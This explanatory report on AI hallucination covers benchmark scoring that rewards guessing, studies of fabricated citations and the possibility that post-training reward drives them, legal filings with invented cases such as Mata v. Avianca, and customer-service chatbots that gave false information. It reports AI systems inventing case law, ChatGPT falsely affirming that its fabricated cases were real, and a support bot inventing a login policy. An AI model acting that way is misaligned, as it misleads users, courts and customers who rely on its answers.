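Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of this table apply the scoring rule to their results, per 100 questions.

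| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −46.4 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini is far ahead, but even GPT-5-mini would have scored better by declining every question.

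Grading can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent. But under scoring that deducts one point per error, it raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. They propose that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

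These results show that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not that the scores caused today's models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It tested 12 open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, with predictions registered in advance. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

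Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. The models may simply have been following an instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones, and only one person checked the software that judged the citations.

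Even so, the pretraining theorem alone doesn't easily explain fake citations, given their low rate in base models. Base models may invent few citations because they offer few. Fake citations like the lawyer's appear to become common during post-training, even though, as Kalai and colleagues note, post-training also reduces other falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions. It can teach a model to stop repeating a conspiracy theory while also teaching it that a good legal answer contains case names.

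### Fluency without truth

A language model produces real and invented citations by the same procedure, so a reader can't reliably tell them apart by their wording. The model can format a fictional case perfectly because citation format follows a pattern, while the existence of a particular case is an arbitrary fact. A person who was bluffing might be vague about the year or the court, but a model tends to give both because real citations include them.

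Post-training may strengthen this habit. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A human rater who doesn't look up the cases could easily do the same.

The model's internal probabilities give some indication that an answer may be wrong. The pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but became less so after reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. A chatbot user, however, sees only the words. Asking again can help reveal the uncertainty, as with the three different birthdays, but someone who asks only once sees a single date, stated confidently.

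### Retrieval and the errors it leaves

Retrieval is the usual remedy for gaps in a model's memory. The system turns the question into a search, fetches documents from a database or the web, and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Several studies have found that this reduces hallucination, but errors remain common. Naboulsi cites rates of 17 to 33 percent for commercial legal research tools that use retrieval.

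The search itself can cause errors by returning the wrong document. A decision about coffee spilled in a restaurant could match the lawyer's question better than the relevant airline case, and the chatbot would then apply a real decision from the wrong area of law. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from memory and produce *Halloran* after all. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy grading rewards a guess in this situation just as it does when there is no search.

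The model can also misread the right document. Court judgments often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a model summarizing one can mistakenly present that argument as the court's ruling. A model can even make mistakes about a single word in the question. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. A model receives that word as a few chunks such as "EEP", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

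A false claim is harder to catch when the cited source is real. The chatbot might cite a genuine decision as proof that airlines must always pay for burns, when the court held the opposite. The name, volume and page would all be correct, so looking up the citation would seem to confirm the claim, and a reader would have to read the decision to find the mistake. Retrieval may replace some errors that a quick search exposes with others that take much longer to find. Naboulsi's fabrication rates don't include these errors, because the study measured only whether cited sources exist, not whether they support the claim.

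### How often current models guess

Rates of hallucination depend heavily on the questions and on what the tester counts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without search. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the testing firm's October 2026 revision, the hallucination rate is

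wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 percent. The firm reported a rate of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

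The full range of hallucination rates is probably wider than 4 to 59 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October test, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Dividing 22 by the 32 percent of questions it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

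Fable 5.1 got about 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, so roughly a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, not 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score at 54, got about 59 right and 5 wrong, so about one in 14 of its definite answers was wrong. Fable 5.1's accuracy was nine points higher than Carbon's, but its net score was eight points lower. A lawyer who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but one who can't should prefer Carbon.

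The lowest hallucination rates have fallen this year. In spring 2026 the lowest that Artificial Analysis listed was 17 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. It probably affected hallucination rates less, because questions that a model answers correctly don't count toward them.

### What moves the rate

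Much of the difference in hallucination rates between models comes from how willing they are to decline a question. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions 38.8 percent of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30 percent of questions and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Llama declined to answer far more often. However, many users would give up on an assistant that declined about half of all questions, as GPT-5-mini did.

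A model that declines to answer can still state falsehoods. For *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, researchers read 64 responses in which models had abstained. Eleven (17 percent) still contained false or invented claims about related subjects. A chatbot could say it has no record of *Halloran* and then recommend another fictional case.

More reasoning often does not help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering factual questions from memory. It measured wrong answers as a share of all questions, unlike Artificial Analysis. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised that share by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. About 95 percent of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer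 when reasoning less. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because it declined more questions.

Transcripts from Zhao and colleagues suggest how extra reasoning can make a model more confident in a guess. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" about the date of an award, and invented details that supported the guess. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17 percent of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46 percent at low effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so its 17 percent mark came later than the 46 percent mark at low effort.

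In newer models, more reasoning changes hallucination rates little in either direction. On the grid-based part of *HalluWorld* (2026), which compares a model's statements with a reference world, GPT-5.5's rate was about 5 percent both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 percent without reasoning to 8.1 percent at maximum effort, though on questions about causes it rose more, from 19.7 to 27.1 percent.

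Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The two results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared more reasoning with less. Both groups agree that turning reasoning on can help. Some reasoning can help a model recall a real case it has stored. If the model has no such case stored, further reasoning without a search adds no information about which cases exist, but it may make the model more likely to name one anyway.

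## Invented citations in court filings

Court filings offer some of the best evidence of how hallucinations do harm in practice. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up the cases a brief cites, anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, and judges explain in writing what went wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. Judge Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated June 22, 2023, describes how they looked for support.

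Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it made them up. Naboulsi later ran an experiment and also found that fabrication rose sharply when the user asked for citations.

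One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It had a docket number and a volume and page citation, but these belonged to unrelated cases. It named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different appeals court. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text began with a man's wrongful death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and it cited several other decisions that do not exist.

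The lawyers had several chances to catch the error:

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Check the lawyers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | Schwartz wrote the brief from excerpts generated by ChatGPT | Looking up every case, which he knew he could do on free websites |
| March 1 | His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it after reading it for style | Reading any of the cited cases |
| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases | Searching again and withdrawing the brief |
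| April 11–12 | Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies | Admitting that they could not find the cases |
| April 25 | LoDuca filed ChatGPT's excerpts as copies | Reading the opening of *Varghese*, which contradicts itself |

Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, though Castel could not establish whether this was before the March filing or only before the April one. Schwartz testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He first offered this exchange as proof that ChatGPT had misled him, and later claimed that it had confirmed his suspicions. ChatGPT's answer was no substitute for looking the case up, because the same model had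 produced the citation.

The lawyers admitted on May 25 that ChatGPT had generated the cases. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge the fake opinions named as an author. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases after the warnings in March and April. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had told the truth then.

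### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The single entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

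The list held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to entries downloaded by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Six weeks later the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

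The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin gave Robert counts of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. He attributes the decline to better AI models. These counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, 232 more than the list held in December. Those older decisions took time to find, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. There has been more time to find decisions from the early quarters, which makes the decline look steeper than it is.

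People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries in Vaquill's count (59 percent), and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). The gap is wider in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributed 64 percent of entries to people without lawyers and 18 percent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. People without lawyers may use chatbots more, check less or have no database to check against, but the counts don't show which of these explain the gap. US entries involving lawyers have also risen, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

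Most entries involve an invented case. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports invented cases or citations in 91 percent of 342 US entries up to October 2025. Of the 50 newest entries in a late-January 2026 version of Charlotin's list, 47 involve fabricated material, 17 a misrepresented source and 10 a false quotation, with some entries in more than one group. Fabrication may rank first partly because an invented case is easier to catch than a misstated one.

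The list does not give an error rate. Charlotin warns that it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a case becomes visible only if someone notices the error and the court then writes about it. Coverage also varies by collector. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. About two-thirds of Charlotin's US cases came from federal courts, although state courts hear most American lawsuits.

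Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. The comparison is flawed because the 955 exclude every error that nobody caught, and the 40 million must include a great many cases in which nobody used AI to write a brief. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which may be right but can't be established from his list.

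A list of detected cases can't show how often court filings contain invented citations, but an audit of randomly chosen briefs would. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and preprint moderators had caught only a fraction of them.

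### Research tools made for lawyers

Schwartz used a general chatbot that answered without looking up cases. Legal publishers sell tools that retrieve real cases before answering, and LexisNexis advertised one of them, Lexis+ AI, as providing "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The 17 to 33 percent range that Naboulsi cites comes from this study.

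The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 concerned a particular court or period, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers scored the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it included anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer without sources, as incomplete. Another reviewer independently scored 48 of the answers and gave the same label 85 percent of the time.

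| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI across all questions, mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. When it did give one, it hallucinated nearly half the time (last column, calculated from the others).

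Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as holding the opposite of what the court decided. It also presented a defendant's position as the court's own, and described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it supplied a real decision by another judge.

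Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citation lawyers needed to spot the error.

These figures are old. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, when Westlaw's tool appeared to rely on GPT-4, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterwards. The rates also apply to whole answers, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

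In the later paper *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested free chatbots rather than professional tools. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57 percent of its citations, a statistically significant step backwards. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, if the errors were independent.

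Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so checking the citations took longer. This doesn't fit well with Charlotin's view that better models explain the decline in incidents. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and many lawyers pay for stronger models than the free ones.

### Three cases from 2026, and a court's own error

In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content* reports that the judges also listed six steps lawyers should take when they use AI.

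There are other cases like *Farris*. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. By Vaquill's count, about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each tool, so these numbers can't show which tools are safer.

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers were the first to report that the cited cases could not be found. That safeguard depends on at least one side doing its own research. If neither does, only the court is left to find the errors. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge removing lawyers on both sides of a dispute. The dispute appears to be *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which both sides filed invented cases.

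Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion shows that large firms can also file invented citations. Schwartz could blame a limited research subscription, but a leading Wall Street firm almost certainly had access to the main databases. The motion was an emergency filing, so time pressure may have mattered more than access.

Judges have also relied on invented citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted four US entries involving judges in 2025 and four more in 2026 by late July.

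An invented case can do more damage once it appears in a judgment, because other people may treat it as law. Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his opinion, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text anyway, with links to the other fake cases it cited. The companies replaced the text with an image within a few days, but until then someone searching either database for *Varghese* could have found it.

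### What courts have done about it

Courts most often issue a warning. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 21 ended with a warning and five with a fine or an order to pay costs. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court described deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they had supported as a coverup.

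Some judges have imposed harsher penalties. In Florida, a court awarded more than $85,000 in attorney fees and referred a lawyer for discipline, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. A judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers from practicing before it for six months. People without lawyers can lose their cases. In Maine in June 2023, a judge dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's fees.

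The share of US cases that led to monetary sanctions or disciplinary referrals fell from 2025 to 2026 in Langham's figures, although she describes a crackdown. In 2025, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases (19 percent) and referred 59 (11 percent) to disciplinary authorities. In 2026, up to late July, they imposed monetary sanctions in 58 of 668 cases (9 percent) and made 21 referrals (3 percent). Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a sanctions decision, so the true fall may be smaller. People without lawyers made up about 60 percent of cases in both years, so a change in who was caught doesn't explain the fall.

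By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use or limiting it. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule and decided against it. Lawyers already have a duty to check their citations, so a certificate mainly serves as a reminder. LoDuca had signed his brief under penalty of perjury, and it still contained invented citations.

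There is little evidence that sanctions or rules reduce errors. US cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, after *Mata* had made the danger widely known. Liu and colleagues note that one federal court in Indiana justified a tougher penalty by finding that lesser ones had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". But AI use was growing over the same period, and there might have been more cases without the fines. The bar also can't discipline people who represent themselves, and they account for 59 percent of US entries.

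Even a direct warning sometimes fails to stop lawyers from filing fake citations. The technology writer Mike Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, filed a corrected brief after a court caught fake cases in the original, and that the new brief contained more of them. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, a lawyer submitted many of them after learning of the problem, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer argued that 90 percent of the citations were accurate, but the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

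Florida's rule could provide a better test if researchers compared filings there with filings in similar states that have no such rule. They would have to check a sample of briefs themselves, because judges who enforce a new rule may look harder for violations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions another proposal by Oliver Roberts, which would make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. The resulting list would be more complete, but it would still include only errors that someone had caught.

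### Automatic citation checking

Software can do much of the checking that Schwartz and LoDuca skipped. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal text, mostly from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers widely used AI. They inserted five kinds of errors and had AI models look for them, with and without the ability to search legal databases and the web. With search, GPT-5 caught 82.8 percent of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it.

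| Type of error | Share caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| Real case misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Quotation altered | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The score for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. People without a paid subscription have the same problem, so Liu and colleagues want courts to make all opinions available for free. They also suggest screening documents as they arrive at the courthouse.

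These percentages cover only the errors that the software caught. A court would need to know how often it flags correct citations, since a clerk who sees many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. The inserted errors may also be easier to find than those in real AI-assisted briefs. But a checker like this would very probably have caught the filing in *Mata*, where most of the cited cases did not exist. It would miss about one in six misrepresented cases, the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues found in professional tools. If lawyers adopt both citation checkers and professional tools, invented cases could become rare while misstatements of real cases remain.

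### Negligence or AI failure

These cases record negligence by lawyers as well as a failure of AI. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. LoDuca signed a brief without reading any of the cases it cited, which would have been careless whether ChatGPT or a trainee had written it.

But negligence cannot be the whole explanation, because careless lawyers existed long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues describe hallucinated citations as exceedingly rare before generative AI. Their software found more than ten genuine mistakes in briefs from that earlier period, such as a volume number typed as 216 instead of 276. Someone who follows up a typing error can still find a real case, whereas an invented case like *Varghese* doesn't exist.

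The argument is also weaker for people without legal training, who file most of the documents on Charlotin's list. A few professionals have a reasonable excuse too. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The judge attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and imposed no sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

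*Mata* easily meets the AI Incident Database's causal test, since the harm would probably not have happened without the cases ChatGPT invented. The incident also required the lawyers' failure to check those cases, and the lawyers can deserve all of the blame even though ChatGPT's output was one of the causes.

Lawyers should now expect a model to invent cases sometimes, but they still can't tell which of its citations are false until they look them up. The first point is a better objection to calling these errors erratic, since an erratic failure is one that users could not easily foresee. Schwartz testified in 2023 that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. By February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit had little patience with lawyers who pleaded ignorance, given all the news coverage and training on the subject.

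## The Air Canada ruling and other customer-service errors

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about refunds has no professional duty to check the answer, as a lawyer does with a court filing, and can often check it only with the company itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known dispute of this kind, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer.

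### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are lower prices for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow requests after the trip.

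Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for $845.38 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). On November 11, an Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, though there is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied for a refund on November 17 and was still emailing the airline in February. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

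Moffatt claimed $880. In February 2024, Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, awarded only $650.88 in damages because discounted tickets would also have carried taxes and airport charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 based on the fares itemized in the decision, but two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favor, reduced them.

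### How the tribunal reasoned

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information and causing them a loss when they rely on it.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's advice contradicted the airline's policy |
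| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Taken literally, this would have excused mistakes by its human staff too. Rivers understood it to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything there. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You,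 Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

The tribunal's reasoning is weakest on negligence. Rivers explained why Moffatt did not need to check a second page, but not what the airline should have done to prevent the error. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this gap and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by describing how it had trained and tested the chatbot, since a company can take care and still publish false information. The airline offered no such evidence, and it relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

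Moffatt could enforce the order through British Columbia's Provincial Court, but other courts do not have to follow the decision. Rivers decided the case on documents alone, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem only superficially.

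The principle is much older than the ruling. Sookman cites an early-1970s case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed. Sookman also cites a British Columbia judge who wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question".

### Was it a hallucination?

Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he made no finding about how it produced the answer. An airline spokesperson later said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*.

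If so, an employee or contractor probably wrote the wrong sentence, or wrote a correct one that nobody updated when the policy changed, and neither would be a hallucination. National Magazine concludes that the chatbot did not use AI. This goes further than the spokesperson's statement, because older chatbots often used machine learning to match a question to a prepared answer, and such a system can pick the wrong one. The chatbot's answer in the best-known customer-service error was therefore unreliable, but the cause is unknown.

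The incident databases attribute the error to AI more definitely than the evidence supports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) calls the chatbot "AI-powered" and attributes the loss to the AI system's malfunction. The machine-assigned labels in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* classify the case as "False or misleading information", unintentional, and caused mainly by AI. If a person wrote the chatbot's incorrect advice, the main cause was human. Because the case is labelled "False or misleading information" rather than "lack of capability or robustness", the narrower counts of unreliable AI omit it.

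Many of the news reports behind this entry assumed that the chatbot was a modern AI system. One doubtful entry hardly changes a total of about a thousand, but the same mistake could easily affect others.

The remedy also depends on the cause. The airline could fix a bad script by correcting one sentence, but until then every customer who triggered it would have received the same wrong advice. A language model might have given different customers different answers, and correcting the website would not necessarily have stopped the errors. The case is still an erratic failure, but it isn't evidence of how often language models invent policies.

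### Two systems that did invent their answers

The coding tool Cursor provides a clearer example. In April 2025, some users found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that support replied by email under the name "Sam" and said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. eWeek reported that the email called "one device per subscription" a "core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist.

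The real cause was a race condition (an error that depends on the order in which events happen) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. A support agent who didn't know about the bug could have said they didn't know the cause, but the AI system invented a policy to explain it. Users posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologized on Reddit. The company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labeling AI-written support emails.

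The second example is from Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and neither has completed specialist training in plastic surgery. On April 3, 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website three questions about their qualifications. The chatbot gave the doctors a different specialist title each time, and two of the three titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

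According to the court record published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued the company, both sides agreed that the company's web pages and FAQs contained no false claims about the two men's qualifications. The chatbot was therefore not repeating an error from those pages. The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on this material. The website did advertise specialist titles held by other doctors who worked there, so the model may have attached those titles to the wrong people.

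After a warning letter, the company told the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". These changes stopped the false claims, but presumably also stopped the chatbot from naming the doctors who really were specialists.

### Rulings since Moffatt

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in May 2026. The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges said it was a technical tool under the company's control, as the quick repair had shown. They compared it to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the business offering it. The judges considered it irrelevant that an outside contractor had built the chatbot or that nobody could trace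 how it reached an answer.

This ruling goes further than *Moffatt* in two ways. The association sued under unfair competition law, so it did not need a patient who had lost money. The judges also held the company responsible for its own misleading statements, whether or not it had been careless. They added that it would have failed a test of care anyway, because patients were certain to ask about qualifications and the company should have realized that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. A company can therefore be expected to foresee an error that surprises its customers.

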